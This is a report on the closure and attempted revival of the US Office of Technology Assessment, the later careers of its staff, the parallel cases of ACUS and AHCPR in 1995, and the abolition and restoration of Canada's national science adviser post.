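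Blair's account fits the events of 1995 better. Mack, who led the Senate effort to close OTA, praised its work, and the office had Republican defenders. Gibbons may well be right about a few leaders, and people acting on a grudge would have had good reason to cite duplication instead. But Blair and Gibbons had both spent much of their careers at OTA, and neither explanation leaves much room for the possibility that the critics were partly right about its bias.

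### Attempts at revival

Nobody in Congress introduced a bill to bring OTA back until 2001. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic representative from New Jersey, then began a campaign that others continued after he retired. The Congressional Research Service lists these main attempts:

| Year | Sponsor | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Rush Holt | $20 million a year; 87 cosponsors | Died in committee |
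| 2003 | Rush Holt | $20 million a year; 65 cosponsors | Died in committee |
| 2007 | Senator Chuck Hagel | $25 million a year, within an energy bill | Died in committee |
| 2011 and 2014 | Rush Holt | $2.5 million, added to a spending bill | House rejected both |
| 2016 | Mark Takano | $2.5 million, added to a spending bill | House rejected it, 179–223 |
| 2017 and 2018 | Mark Takano | Restart money, added to a spending bill | House rejected both |
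| 2019 | House Appropriations Committee | $6 million, in the House's own spending bill | House passed it; the final law left it out |

The 2019 attempt to revive the office came closest. Democrats had regained the House, and the committee argued that Congress needed help with subjects such as gene editing, cryptocurrencies and artificial intelligence. But House and Senate negotiators dropped the $6 million and instead added $40 million to GAO's budget, partly for more science staff, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020).

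*Physics Today* puts much of the blame for Congress's failure to revive OTA on a study that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration, whose panel preferred to strengthen GAO and the Congressional Research Service. Panel member Michael McCord told the House science committee that the panel did not oppose a new OTA but doubted it was viable, because Congress had chosen not to restore it for 25 years. This reasoning was somewhat circular, because the panel recommended against revival based on Congress's past refusals, and its advice then contributed to another refusal.

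In 2019, Takano and Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, introduced nearly identical bills that would have renamed OTA the Congressional Office of Technology, let any member of Congress request a study, and allowed staff to give quick briefings without waiting for the board. These changes addressed two of OTA's weaknesses, its narrow constituency and its slowness, but neither bill had advanced by April 2020. The bills could do less about OTA's reputation. Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House science committee, had been in Congress in 1995, and he recalled at the 2019 hearing that many in his party thought OTA duplicated other agencies and had strayed from its nonpartisan purpose.

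OTA appears to have stayed closed through 2026. Blair would still rather restart it than build the same function inside GAO, partly because the law that created OTA remains in place.

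## What the Office of Technology Assessment's staff did next

OTA's staff first learned that they might lose their jobs about ten months ahead, when the Senate's Republicans voted in caucus in December 1994 to recommend closing the office. The loss became almost certain nine weeks ahead, on July 27, 1995, when House and Senate negotiators left OTA out of the next year's spending bill (Sternberg, *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*).

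The months of waiting were probably harder on the staff than a quick decision would have been. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), published six months after the closure, describes "a nearly physical sense of uncertainty". Even on good days, the staff expected the office to lose 20 to 50 percent of its resources, especially people. Committees sent few new requests, all for short projects.

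House members voted three times within twelve hours on Amo Houghton's amendment to save OTA. It passed the first time. House leaders then pressed members to oppose it in a second vote, which the presiding officer closed with the amendment one vote short, while two supporters were still running down the aisle. After an uproar, the leaders allowed a third vote, and the amendment passed easily. The House had voted to keep OTA with a quarter less money, though the repeated votes may be why later accounts disagree about the result. The effort to save OTA then failed on a tie vote in the House-Senate conference.

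### Staying to finish

By late September, Leary reported, some of OTA's 130 or so professionals had already left for other jobs, though nobody seems to have counted how many. Most of the others were still finishing studies while packing boxes and sending out résumés.

The office issued a record 61 reports in fiscal 1995, 16 of them after it had closed. Only 26 were full assessments. The other 35 were background papers, which were usually narrower, and the staff finished some of the 61 by cutting the depth of the analysis or the range of topics. Roger Herdman, the director, told Leary that a big study of peacekeeping was not far enough along to finish, but OTA did publish a background paper on peace operations, so the staff apparently salvaged part of the study. The office dropped some other projects altogether.

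The Office of Technology Assessment reported that staff who had put off their job search to complete their work were, to some extent, taking longer to find new jobs. The office praised their dedication in its annual report, with good reason, but colleagues who left in the spring may have made the better career decision.

Congress eased the closure for staff by paying for 60 days' severance, which would have lasted until about the end of November, and by letting OTA keep 17 people for a few months to close the office. CRA's *OTA closes after 24 years* (1995) reported that someone would answer the telephone until January 31. OTA credited these arrangements partly to Senator Connie Mack, who had led the effort to close it, and thought they had allowed the staff to concentrate on their reports until the last days. That seems plausible, since people who know they will have two more months' pay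 can wait longer before looking for work. The office also prepared to place staff in other careers, but its annual report doesn't describe how.

The staff had no right to another government job. George Brown, a Democrat on OTA's board, told the House on closing day that they could not use the Ramspeck provisions, a route from congressional employment into the civil service. They also had no active civil service status. "We have treated these people poorly," he said. By contrast, staff on loan to the White House science office from other agencies can return to those agencies.

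### Nobody published a count

There appears to be no published count or survey of where OTA's staff went. The annual report says that "in general" they had found good positions, but it gives no figures, and the managers who wrote it had good reason to want this to be true. It may well have been true of the analysts, since more than half of the professional staff held doctorates and most worked on subjects with other possible employers, such as energy and health care.

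xOTA, the alumni network, is the obvious place to look for better evidence. By August 1996 it had produced a directory of former employees and was planning a members' website, a newsletter and yearly updates, according to a notice from the Office of Technology Assessment (1996). Its stated aims were to preserve the memory of OTA's process and culture "as embodied in its staff" and to advance its members' interests. Even a complete set of directories would be less informative than a survey, because it would show where people had ended up but not how long they had been out of work or what they had earned. People who were doing badly also might not have kept in touch.

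Anyone doing the count now could start from the staff list in the annual report. It has 189 names, more than OTA's 143 permanent posts, partly because it includes fellows on one-year appointments. Going by job titles, 116 of the 189 did research or managed it. The other 73, nearly 40%, worked in the director's office or in support. They included secretaries, librarians, editors, accountants, computer technicians and a nurse.

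### Fourteen people

The table below groups 14 people by where they went and separates those whom the closure displaced from those who had left OTA earlier.

| Destination | Displaced by the closure | Left OTA earlier |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Peter Blair, assistant director | Robert Cook-Deegan, fellow in 1982–83 |
| White House | — | John Gibbons, director until 1993; Arati Prabhakar, fellow in 1984–85 |
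| Universities | Todd LaPorte, analyst | — |
| Scientific societies and policy groups | Vary Coates, senior associate; Gerald Epstein, senior analyst | Henry Kelly, staff member |
| Research and writing, employer unclear | John Alic, senior associate | — |
| OTA's own archive project, 1996 | William Creager, fellow; Mary Lou Higgs, Linda Long and Susan Hoffmeyer, publishing; Vincent McCall, computer systems | — |

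Blair ran one of OTA's two research divisions when it closed. He told Statecraft that he spent a few years at Sigma Xi, a scientific honor society, and 20 years at the National Academies. By 2005 or 2006 he was executive director of the Academies' division on engineering and physical sciences, according to a U.S. House hearing record. His move to the Academies was probably the closest thing to a direct transfer, because Congress also turned to them for studies after it closed OTA.

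Alic gave up a tenured university post in the late 1970s to join OTA and stayed until it closed. According to his biography at NNCTA, a network of researchers who assess critical technologies, he has continued to work on technology policy and published an article on health research in 2023. The biography lists no employer after OTA.

Coates, Epstein and LaPorte were among the reviewers of a later Wilson Center publication that dealt partly with technology assessment in Europe. By then, Coates was at the Washington Academy of Sciences, Epstein at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and LaPorte at George Mason University. These affiliations could have been full-time, part-time or unpaid, so they are weak evidence of how the three earned a living.

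The people in the right-hand column are at least as distinguished, but we can't learn from their careers what happens to staff when an office closes. Gibbons left for the White House two years before the closure. Prabhakar spent a year at OTA early in her career and became President Biden's science adviser almost four decades later. Cook-Deegan was already a division director at the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, when OTA appointed him to one of its last advisory panels. Kelly, often described only as a former OTA staff member, was president of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, more than ten years after OTA's final report. He is not on the 1995 staff list, so he had probably left before the closure too.

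The two groups are easy to mix up because most former OTA staff belong in the right-hand column. More than 700 people worked at the office over its 23 years, according to *The OTA Legacy* (1996), the office's electronic archive of its reports. If 189 were there in the last year, more than 500 had already left. Without other information, it is therefore reasonable to assume that a successful former employee left by choice.

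### Who is missing from the record

The table shows work after OTA closed for only five of the 189 people on the staff list, or under 3 percent. A longer search would add more, but mostly people who stayed in science policy and did well there, because hearing records, acknowledgments and professional biographies are more likely to mention them.

The same bias probably explains why nobody in the table went into industry or consulting. Companies seldom publish the names of their analysts, and an engineer who left policy for a private firm would have had little reason to mention in print that she had worked at OTA. The table is therefore not good evidence that such moves were rare.

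The staff list has 39 researchers below the rank of senior analyst, from analysts to research assistants, but the table gives a later post for only one of them, LaPorte. He became an academic, and academic careers are unusually well documented in public. Some of the others no doubt went to graduate school, as Houghton said many of OTA's younger employees had done over the years.

Support staff are even harder to trace. The four in the table are there only because the archive project credited them by name. Higgs managed OTA's publishing, Long put its reports online, Hoffmeyer was a graphic designer and McCall maintained computers. They had some connection with the office's work until the spring of 1996, but there is no trace of them after that. The table includes no secretary, accountant or librarian from the list. The surviving evidence doesn't show whether the closure was easier for these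 73 people than for the analysts, since their skills were less specialized, or harder, since they had fewer outside contacts.

The table supports the modest claim that closing the office did not shut experienced analysts out of their field. It can't be used to estimate how likely they were to find a comparable job or how long that took.

### Carrying on the work privately

Some of the staff hoped to save OTA's work as well as their careers. Coates raised the possibility of privatizing the office in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, published soon after Congress made its decision. She observed that OTA released its reports to the public and Congress at the same time, and that they often influenced members indirectly, through the press and through constituents who had read them. Whether or not she meant it as one, this is a fairly good argument for a private successor,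 because an independent institute could reach journalists and constituents without anyone's permission.

A private institute would have had more trouble with Congress itself, because it could not offer members anything like OTA's balanced board. Herdman told Sternberg that Congress had created the office because advice from the private sector would reflect private agendas. A private institute would also have had trouble getting information, since it could only ask for it. When Blair ran OTA's energy program, federal research managers were sometimes reluctant to share data on the cost and performance of new technologies. OTA could then ask its board members for help, and many of them chaired committees that could issue subpoenas.

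Former staff carried on parts of OTA's work. The archive project, which Creager directed, scanned the office's old reports using software donated by Adobe. Coates and three colleagues lent their own paper copies of rare reports. The project preserved OTA's existing reports but wasn't set up to produce anything new.

Blair tried a different approach at Sigma Xi, where members of university chapters got to know their own representatives in Congress and advised them. Representatives were more likely to listen to a scientist from their home district. The approach worked in some places, he told Statecraft, but training scientists to say something useful to a member of Congress took "enormous effort". It also provided advice from individual scientists, whereas OTA's staff had spent their time comparing and testing what individual experts said.

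### What the careers did not preserve

OTA took years to develop its method of producing reports. At first it expected outside contractors to do most of the work, with a small staff to coordinate them. Blair recalls that the contractors' reports were too technical for committee staff to absorb, so OTA's permanent employees increasingly wrote the reports themselves, using the contractors' material as input. OTA was still adjusting this method near its end. A reorganization that began in fiscal 1994 introduced internal reviewers, known as "project kibitzers", who followed a study from start to finish.

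A typical study team combined people from several disciplines and depended on many others who were never listed as authors. Support staff ran the workshops, paid the contractors and processed hundreds of security clearances, without which OTA could not have studied defense. Its librarians found obscure research material. Houghton told the House that OTA's record depended on its support staff as much as on its analysts. The support staff's later careers are almost impossible to trace, and analysts who moved to universities could not take that support with them.

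Congress preserved the office's physical assets more carefully than its team. The closing staff sent the records to the National Archives and passed computers and furniture to other congressional agencies. Houghton's amendment to preserve OTA's function inside the Library of Congress failed in conference. The office then prepared to place its staff in other careers, and its annual report mentions no plan to keep any group of them together.

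Blair went on to a long, senior career in the same field, at an institution that Congress regularly asks for advice. But decades after OTA closed, he told Statecraft that GAO's technology assessments still lacked the peer review, expert staff and outside advisers that had made OTA's studies strong.

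## Two other agencies cut by the same Congress

The Congress that closed OTA also defunded the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, in the same budget round. ACUS reopened in 2010. Congress came close to abolishing the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR), which studied how well medical care works, but the agency survived with different work and a different name. Neither agency was an unusual target. According to The Business of Government (2010), the same round of budget cuts eliminated hundreds of small programs.

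### A very small adviser

ACUS studies how agencies write rules, settle disputes and hear from the public. It deals with law rather than science, but it worked much like a scientific advisory committee. Congress created it by statute in 1964 but gave it no money until 1968, as Copeland (2010) told the House Judiciary Committee in *The Administrative Conference of the United States*. It had up to 101 members, most of them government officials and about 40 unpaid outsiders.

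*Statement of Jeffrey S. Lubbers* (Lubbers, 2010) reports that the permanent staff of ACUS never exceeded 20 full-time equivalents. Lubbers was its research director from 1982 until it closed. The staff recruited academics to write studies for small fees, took the results through committees of members, and then tried to persuade agencies to adopt the recommendations, since ACUS had no power to order them to. It issued about 200 recommendations before 1995, and by its own count agencies or Congress adopted more than two-thirds of them at least in part. The Social Security Administration estimated that one recommendation, on its appeals process, would save about $85 million. Congress never authorized more than $2.4 million a year for ACUS in the 1990s.

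*An Informal Legislative History of the Reauthorization of the Administrative Conference* (Jensen 2015) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Jensen worked on the revival of ACUS as a House Judiciary Committee lawyer and plainly wanted it to succeed. In 1995 the House voted money only to shut ACUS down. The Senate adopted an amendment by Richard Shelby and Charles Grassley to keep it going with $1.8 million, although Shelby had said that summer that ACUS was "basically a waste of money". House and Senate negotiators sided with the House and provided $600,000 to close ACUS by February 1, 1996, after similar negotiations had ended OTA.

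Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer wrote letters supporting ACUS, and so did senators of both parties, including Grassley and Orrin Hatch, who had also defended OTA. Jensen finds no definitive reason for the closure but offers several possible ones: few members of Congress knew what ACUS did, Republican leaders wanted to shrink the government, and nobody in the Senate leadership spoke up for the agency.

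ACUS also had one group of opponents, among the administrative law judges who decide cases inside agencies. It had recommended that agencies be allowed to review the judges' performance, and had declined to endorse some judges' plan for an independent corps. One chief judge told Congress that the proposal had set off a "firestorm of rhetoric". This opposition may have hurt ACUS, but its obscurity seems the better explanation, because that kept causing trouble for the agency long after the quarrel had faded.

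### What happened to its staff and its work

Lubbers later wrote that when the agency closed, the archives went out "rather hurriedly", the members were left in uncertainty and the staff were laid off without ceremony. Some of the computers went to a new commission on bankruptcy law, where Jensen was general counsel.

As with OTA, nobody seems to have counted where ACUS's staff went, and the people who are easy to trace were senior. Lubbers joined American University's law school in 1996, and Gary Edles, the former general counsel, was a fellow there by 2004. All but two of ACUS's employees were career civil servants, which should have made it easier for them than for OTA's staff to find other federal jobs, but there is no record of how many did.

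Nine months before ACUS closed, Congress had ordered it to make a comprehensive study of employee protections at the General Accounting Office, the Government Printing Office and the Library of Congress. ACUS closed before finishing the study. Two older laws required agencies to consult ACUS before issuing certain rules, which they could no longer do. For more than ten years, members of nearly every Congress introduced bills that would have given ACUS new duties. Some of the drafters may not have known that it had closed. Jensen suggests that some people would see the bills as a sign of dysfunction and others as lasting recognition of ACUS's worth.

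Other organizations continued parts of ACUS's work. The American Bar Association took over its sourcebook on administrative procedure, and House Judiciary Committee staff kept using the 1992 edition for years. Research that needed the agencies' cooperation was harder to replace. Around 2006 the Congressional Research Service commissioned a Syracuse University professor to study how agencies choose the members of their science advisory committees and guard against conflicts of interest. Several agencies were reluctant to take part, even after the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the responsible House subcommittee wrote to ask for their help, and the study was never completed. ACUS might have secured their cooperation, since many of its members were senior officials at those agencies.

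Lubbers's example of the cost is a National Academies study of one part of the Social Security disability program, for which Congress authorized $8.5 million in 2004. He sat on the committee that oversaw the study, and thought ACUS could have done nearly as well for 2 percent of the price. He was a consultant to the reopened ACUS when he said so, and the comparison makes ACUS look better than it should because half of the money went on a national survey. But 2 percent would have been $170,000, more than ACUS had usually spent on research in a year.

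### Fourteen years to reopen

The revival began with Chris Cannon, a Utah Republican who in 2003 took over the House subcommittee responsible for ACUS. He had worked on mining regulation at the Interior Department, and his brother had been a member of ACUS. Cannon wanted support from both parties, so his staff approached Breyer, who brought in Scalia. Scalia had chaired ACUS in the 1970s, and Breyer had been the federal courts' liaison to it for 13 years. They testified together in May 2004, the first Supreme Court justices to appear before the House Judiciary Committee since 1971.

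The bar association lobbied the appropriations committees year after year. Lubbers and Edles testified, and Lubbers advised the subcommittee's staff throughout. Cannon's bill barely changed the 1964 act. It added four new purposes for ACUS, including improving the use of science in regulation. But its drafters avoided the phrase "sound science", which Democrats associated with deregulation. President Bush signed the bill in October 2004, just over three months after Cannon introduced it.

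That law authorized about $3 million a year for fiscal 2005 to 2007, but Congress appropriated nothing. Some House members believed that the White House budget office already did the same job. OTA's critics had made a similar claim about the Congressional Research Service and GAO. Cannon's staff commissioned a memorandum to correct the House members. In July 2008, after Cannon had lost his party's primary, a second law authorized $3.2 million a year through fiscal 2011.

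Congress finally funded ACUS in March 2009, during a recession, with $1.5 million in a large spending bill. ACUS could not spend the money without a chair. Its supporters considered a provision that lets a vice chair act without Senate confirmation, but decided to wait for a nominee. While they waited, ACUS hired no one and spent nothing, and the House Appropriations Committee cited this in refusing to increase the next year's budget. President Obama nominated the law professor Paul Verkuil in November 2009, the Senate confirmed him in March 2010, and the members met that December for the first time in 15 years. Lubbers, who had kept the old files in his basement, told Congress that he was looking forward to returning them.

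ACUS has stayed small. The White House's *Other Independent Agencies* (2026), part of the president's budget for fiscal 2027, requests $3.43 million and 14 full-time-equivalent staff for it. Its authorization expired again in 2011. The House voted 382–23 to renew it but the Senate never did, though Congress has kept funding it. A staff chart from January 2025 shows the chair vacant (ACUS, 2025). ACUS is evidently still working, since it asked in October 2026 for views on how agencies handle public comments, according to the National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input* (2026).

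### The agency that gave up its guidelines

Congress created AHCPR in 1989 by turning an existing research center into a full agency. Gray, Gusmano and Collins (2003) write in *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* that it met little opposition. But in a separate history of the agency's creation, Gray writes that it emerged from budget negotiations late that year, became tied to a dispute over how the government should pay doctors, and almost didn't come about. Both accounts can be right if few people objected to the agency itself.

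AHCPR funded research and helped develop practice guidelines, which advise doctors on how to treat particular conditions. Its troubles are usually attributed to a December 1994 guideline on acute low back pain, which found little reason to operate on most patients. Back surgeons attacked the guideline and lobbied the new Republican majority to stop funding the agency. According to Gray, Gusmano and Collins, AHCPR narrowly escaped elimination in 1995. Congress cut its budget by about a fifth. The agency then stopped issuing guidelines and began paying outside centers to review the medical evidence, leaving medical societies and others to decide what doctors should do with it.

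The story may overstate the surgeons' influence, although it is plausible because they had an obvious motive and a well-timed opportunity. ACUS lost all its funding that year without opponents nearly as well organized, and the same majority was looking for small agencies to close whether or not anyone had complained about them.

John Eisenberg, a health services researcher, became AHCPR's director in 1997 and led it through its transition, according to AHRQ's *A Brief History*. In 1999 Congress reauthorized the agency with overwhelming support as the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), replacing "Policy" in its name with "Quality". The agency's work changed along with its name. It is harder to establish that the US AI testing center's work has changed with its new names since 2025.

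The new work included research on preventing medical errors, for which AHRQ became the lead federal agency. AHRQ requested $279 million for fiscal 2004, an increase of $29 million. Almost a third of the request, $84 million, was for patient safety, a subject that no medical specialty was likely to campaign against. But in 2003 Gray, Gusmano and Collins were still asking why this kind of research had trouble getting money from a government that spent vast sums on basic biomedical science.

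Giving up guidelines did not protect AHRQ permanently. In March 2025, decades after AHRQ had made peace with the surgeons, its own parent department, Health and Human Services, announced that it would merge the agency with the department's planning and evaluation office. The department laid off many of AHRQ's staff that spring. These changes were part of a much wider reorganization, which the department began without waiting for a new law.

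### OTA, ACUS and AHCPR side by side

| | OTA | ACUS | AHCPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size before the cuts | 143 staff posts; about $21 million a year | At most 20 staff; about $2 million a year | Well over $100 million a year, much of it for outside research |
| Main allies | Committee chairs, most of whom had just lost their posts; a few senior Republicans | Two Supreme Court justices, the bar association, senators of both parties | Health researchers |
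| Main enemies | House Republican leaders, some of whom resented its missile-defense reports | Some administrative law judges | Back surgeons |
| Founding law | 1972 act, never repealed | 1964 act, never repealed | 1989 act, rewritten in 1999 |
| What it gave up | Offered to accept a smaller budget | Nothing on record | Its guideline program |
| Result | Closed in 1995 and never reopened | Closed in 1995–96, reopened in 2010 | Survived with a smaller budget, then grew |

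Congress had created all of these agencies by statute, so legal footing does not explain the different results. OTA and ACUS are the closest comparison because Congress defunded both in the same year but left their founding laws in force, and Grassley and Hatch supported both. Having a statute made ACUS simpler to reopen, since Cannon only had to amend it, but OTA's supporters had the same advantage and failed to reopen OTA.

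Price doesn't fully explain why Congress revived ACUS but not OTA, either. ACUS restarted with $1.5 million, and in 2016 the House refused OTA $2.5 million. Members may have expected OTA's budget to grow back to $20 million or more, whereas nobody expected that of ACUS. The way supporters asked for the money probably mattered too. Most of OTA's requests were amendments that the House had to vote on separately, so opponents could reject them without voting against anything else. ACUS's money was already in a 466-page bill that funded much of the government.

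ACUS also had less competition than OTA. Breyer testified in 2004 that he had found no other institution able to do ACUS's job, while the National Academies and GAO had taken on some of OTA's, leaving less for a new OTA to do. Obscurity also served ACUS better than it served OTA, since hardly anyone had noticed ACUS close or had a reason to object when it came back.

AHCPR's concession is the most appealing lesson here, but it is hard to apply. AHCPR could drop guidelines because it had plenty of other work, which outside researchers wanted to continue. OTA had no comparable program to drop. Its critics objected to particular reports or to the whole office, and it would have had no purpose without its assessments. ACUS could perhaps have withdrawn its proposal about the judges, but that would not have won over the members of Congress who had never heard of ACUS.

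The order of events also weakens the case that AHCPR survived because it gave up its guideline program. The agency seems to have ended the program only after surviving the worst of the attack, although its leaders may have given private assurances earlier. The concession more plausibly explains the overwhelming vote of 1999 than the agency's narrow survival in 1995. AHCPR also had an advantage over OTA in 1995 because it belonged to a cabinet department in a Democratic administration that had some reason to bargain for it, while OTA was part of Congress and could appeal only to Congress.

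OTA closed despite its founding law, and ACUS closed despite having a tiny budget and no powerful enemy, so none of these conditions guarantees survival. Three cases are too few to show which difference saved AHCPR, because it differed from the other two in size, purpose, allies and place in government. All three also come from a single Congress that was unusually keen to abolish agencies. A fair test would have to include the obscure programs and record which of them offered concessions before anyone knew the outcome.

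## Canada's science advisers, abolished and restored

Canadian governments have appointed a chief science adviser at least four times since 1969, and the first three posts had all disappeared by 2008. *A brief history of science advice and key advisors in Canada* (Dufour, 2020) traces these advisers from Robert Uffen, a geophysicist appointed in 1969. Uffen thought that an adviser's influence might depend less on scientific ability than on the ability "to trade information and assess rumours".

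The two most recent advisers are Arthur Carty, who served from 2004 to 2008, and Mona Nemer, who has served since 2017. The executive created both offices without legislation. Canada has also closed two advisory bodies that had their own statutes, the Science Council and the National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy.

### An office with one permanent employee

Prime Minister Paul Martin, a Liberal, chose Carty as National Science Advisor in late 2003. Carty, a chemist, had run the National Research Council, the government's main research organization, for ten years. He started the job in April 2004 in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet.

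The post was prestigious, but Martin had given it few resources. Carty told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology in March 2008 that he had started without a job description and was the office's only permanent employee until an executive assistant joined him in 2006 (*Evidence*, 2008). By his count, his British counterpart had 120 staff and his American counterpart had 60. The office spent about $815,000 in its last full year (all amounts in this section are in Canadian dollars).

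Some people blamed Carty for taking the job before negotiating a clear mandate, according to Research Money's *Government closes Office of the National Science Advisor*. He asked Martin for a stronger mandate in early 2005 but did not get it. He said at the time that without a way to get advice to the highest levels, "I'm not going to be very effective".

Carty had some access to Martin. The prime minister sometimes phoned him at weekends, once from a G8 summit in Scotland to ask about an article in *Science* criticizing Genome Canada, a research funder. But their meetings were informal, and when a Conservative member asked how many there had been, Carty gave no number. He said Martin never asked him to take on climate change. The committee's chair, James Rajotte, also a Conservative, recalled private conversations in which Carty had seemed frustrated with Martin. Carty agreed that he had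 lacked regular access to the prime minister and the cabinet.

Most of Carty's listed achievements were things he helped other people do. His office argued for the Council of Canadian Academies, which assesses the state of the science on policy questions and received a $30 million endowment. It also contributed to the decision to spend $150 million on the International Polar Year, a research program involving more than 60 countries. He brought together the heads of the research agencies, who had not previously shared information in this way, and held dinners for deputy ministers, the civil servants who run departments. Such contributions are hard to credit to one office. An observer of federal science policy told Research Money that the office "never had an impact on anything". That is harsher than the record supports, but Research Money found that the office's work rarely led to concrete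 reports or government action.

### The move to Industry Canada and the closure

Stephen Harper's Conservatives took office in early 2006. That May the new head of the public service, Kevin Lynch, moved Carty's office out of the Privy Council Office to Industry Canada, the department for industry and science. Carty said many scientists saw this as a demotion. Lynch moved several other small secretariats out at the same time, so the aim may have been partly to tidy up. Carty had also got on badly with Lynch's predecessor under the Liberals. He told the committee that he did not know the full story. He also pointed out an advantage of the move, since ministers bring proposals to cabinet and he had not had a minister to do that for him.

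In practice, the move left Carty with less to do. His new mandate, set out in a letter from the industry minister, covered only three areas. He was not asked to join the cross-country consultations for the government's national science and technology strategy, published in May 2007. When asked, he said that Harper had never sought his advice.

Carty learned in October 2007 that his office would close early the next year. Harper later told the House of Commons that Carty was an eminent Canadian who had "voluntarily" retired. Carty wanted it to be "unambiguously clear" that he had announced his retirement only after hearing that his job would no longer exist. The office closed on March 31, 2008, according to Research Money's *Arthur Carty critical of government decision to eliminate national science advisor position*.

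He had five months' notice and was near the end of a long career, so the closure probably hurt him less than it would have hurt a younger employee. Several of the office's executives were on secondment from other departments and could return to them, like the borrowed staff at the White House science office. The Canadian office's executive director, Kevin Fitzgibbons, left before the news came and became director of the science and technology division at the foreign ministry in the summer of 2007. Paul Dufour replaced him on an interim basis and sat beside Carty at the March hearing, though the transcript records no testimony from him. By 2020 Dufour was a senior fellow at a science policy institute at the University of Ottawa. It is unclear what happened to the executive assistant.

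### A council instead of an adviser

The government said it was reorganizing science advice, not abandoning it. Rajotte told Carty that advice had been too scattered, so the government had merged the functions of his office and two advisory committees into a new Science, Technology and Innovation Council. The chemist Howard Alper led the council, whose 18 members included university presidents, company heads and three deputy ministers. Colin Carrie, another Conservative on the committee, pointed out that the council had a written mandate and would publish regular reports comparing Canadian science with the rest of the world's, neither of which Carty's office had when it started.

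This was a reasonable argument, and Carty's own complaints about his mandate supported it. He said he had nothing against the council but thought Canada needed a full-time adviser too. "The daily advice on science issues—where does that go?" he asked. Council members serve part-time and mostly study topics the government gives them, whereas a full-time adviser can answer a minister's question about bird flu the same day.

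Carty also doubted that the council would be independent, with three deputy ministers among its members, or that it would make its advice public. Carrie replied that Carty was a public servant too. The council's advice to ministers was confidential, but Carty was too pessimistic about its other work, since Research Money later wrote that the council had reported on the state of federal science.

Carty's warning about continuity was harder to answer. Before the new council, Canada had had the Science Council, then a National Advisory Board on Science and Technology, then an Advisory Council on Science and Technology. Carty said that repeatedly dismantling advisory bodies forced each new one to "constantly start afresh", with few lessons from the last. He thought the new council worked much like its immediate predecessor, which had not been very successful.

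Two Conservatives and an independent member spent much of the hearing on Carty's expenses instead. His travel and hospitality had averaged about $100,000 a year, roughly an eighth of the budget. One member asked about an opera evening that turned out to predate Carty's appointment, and others asked about an 87-cent coffee. Carty answered that the minister had made him an international ambassador for Canadian science. Scott Brison, the Liberal who had pushed for the hearing, apologized to him on the committee's behalf. None of this shows that expenses caused the closure, and a letter from the industry minister praising Carty's work, written two months after he learned of the decision, suggests that they did not.

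The change of governing party seems to be the most important cause of the office's closure. The office was Martin's personal project, and it had no record that Harper's ministers valued and no users who would miss it. These weaknesses made it easy to close, but they had all existed under Martin, who kept it open.

### The return in 2017

Canada then had no national science adviser for nine and a half years. In their 2015 election campaign, the Liberals promised to bring the post back, and they won. The science minister, Kirsty Duncan, established it in December 2016, according to the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Canada gets a Chief Science Advisor* (2016), and Nemer started on September 26, 2017. Even a government that had promised an adviser took nearly two years to appoint one. University Affairs' *U of Ottawa cardiac researcher named Canada’s new chief science advisor* noted that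 applications had closed eight months before the appointment.

Nemer is a medical researcher who had been the University of Ottawa's vice-president for research. Part of her mandate was to advise on how federal scientists could speak freely about their work, which had been a contentious issue in the Harper years. The Liberals were meanwhile winding down the council that the Conservatives had replaced Carty with, so neither party had followed Carty's advice to have both an adviser and a council. In June 2026 Nemer was still saying that Canada was putting a science and technology council in place.

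| | National Science Advisor, 2004–2008 | Chief Science Advisor, since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Privy Council Office, then Industry Canada | Industry department |
| Annual budget | About $815,000 in the last full year | $2 million at first; about $4 million in 2025 |
| Staff | 1 permanent employee, later 2, plus people on secondment | About 24 |
| Prime ministers served | Martin and Harper, of different parties | Trudeau and Carney, both Liberals |
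| How the post has fared | Closed after four years | Renewed in 2020, 2022 and 2024 |

Nemer's office is much larger than Carty's, but its legal footing is not much better. The cabinet created her position by an order in council that formally appointed her special adviser to the Minister of Science, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #89 for Industry, Science and Technology* (2017). The order also sets out her mandate. The cabinet probably relied on a clause in the Government of Canada's *Public Service Employment Act* (2003) that lets it appoint a special adviser to any minister and set the salary. The clause doesn't require such appointments, so a government that wanted no science adviser could leave the position empty. Justin Trudeau had a majority in the House of Commons in 2017 and could have passed a law establishing the post, but he did not.

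Nemer has said that she holds her appointment on "good behaviour", which in Canadian practice usually means that the government can remove her only for cause. This protects her from dismissal over unwelcome advice, but the government does not have to renew her appointment when her term ends.

Nemer's terms have been short. The first ended in September 2020, when she was helping to lead a national study of COVID-19 immunity. On the day it was due to end, the Privy Council Office would not tell The Logic directly whether she was still in the job. The government renewed her term that year and again in 2022. The Prime Minister's Office (2024) announced a three-year term from September 25, 2024. Nemer later reminded members of Parliament that the Liberals had been 20 points behind in the polls when she accepted it. The term would probably have run into a Conservative government, but the Liberals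 won the 2025 election under Mark Carney.

### Criticism from the opposition

Conservative members questioned the value of Nemer's post at a hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research on November 26, 2025 (*Evidence*, 2025). Vincent Ho asked what taxpayers got for her $393,000 salary, how anyone could measure her performance, and what she had accomplished in the past week. Nemer replied that taxpayers were paying for independent advice and for an office that challenges the government, and that "we need more and not less of that". She said her budget was under $4 million. Another Conservative, Jagsharan Singh Mahal, put it at $4.5 million including her salary. SpaceQ, a trade publication, estimated that questions about the office's mandate, budget and accountability took up nearly half the hearing.

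Ho's question about performance is fair, and any advisory body would struggle to answer it. Nemer told the committee that she does not track which recommendations the government adopts, because doing so would skew her advice. An adviser who counted adoptions might start recommending whatever ministers already wanted. But without a count, her supporters have little to show a skeptical government except examples. Hers were the pandemic and Canada's entry into Horizon Europe, the European Union's research program. By June 2026, she said, the program had brought Canadian researchers more than 60 million euros in two years.

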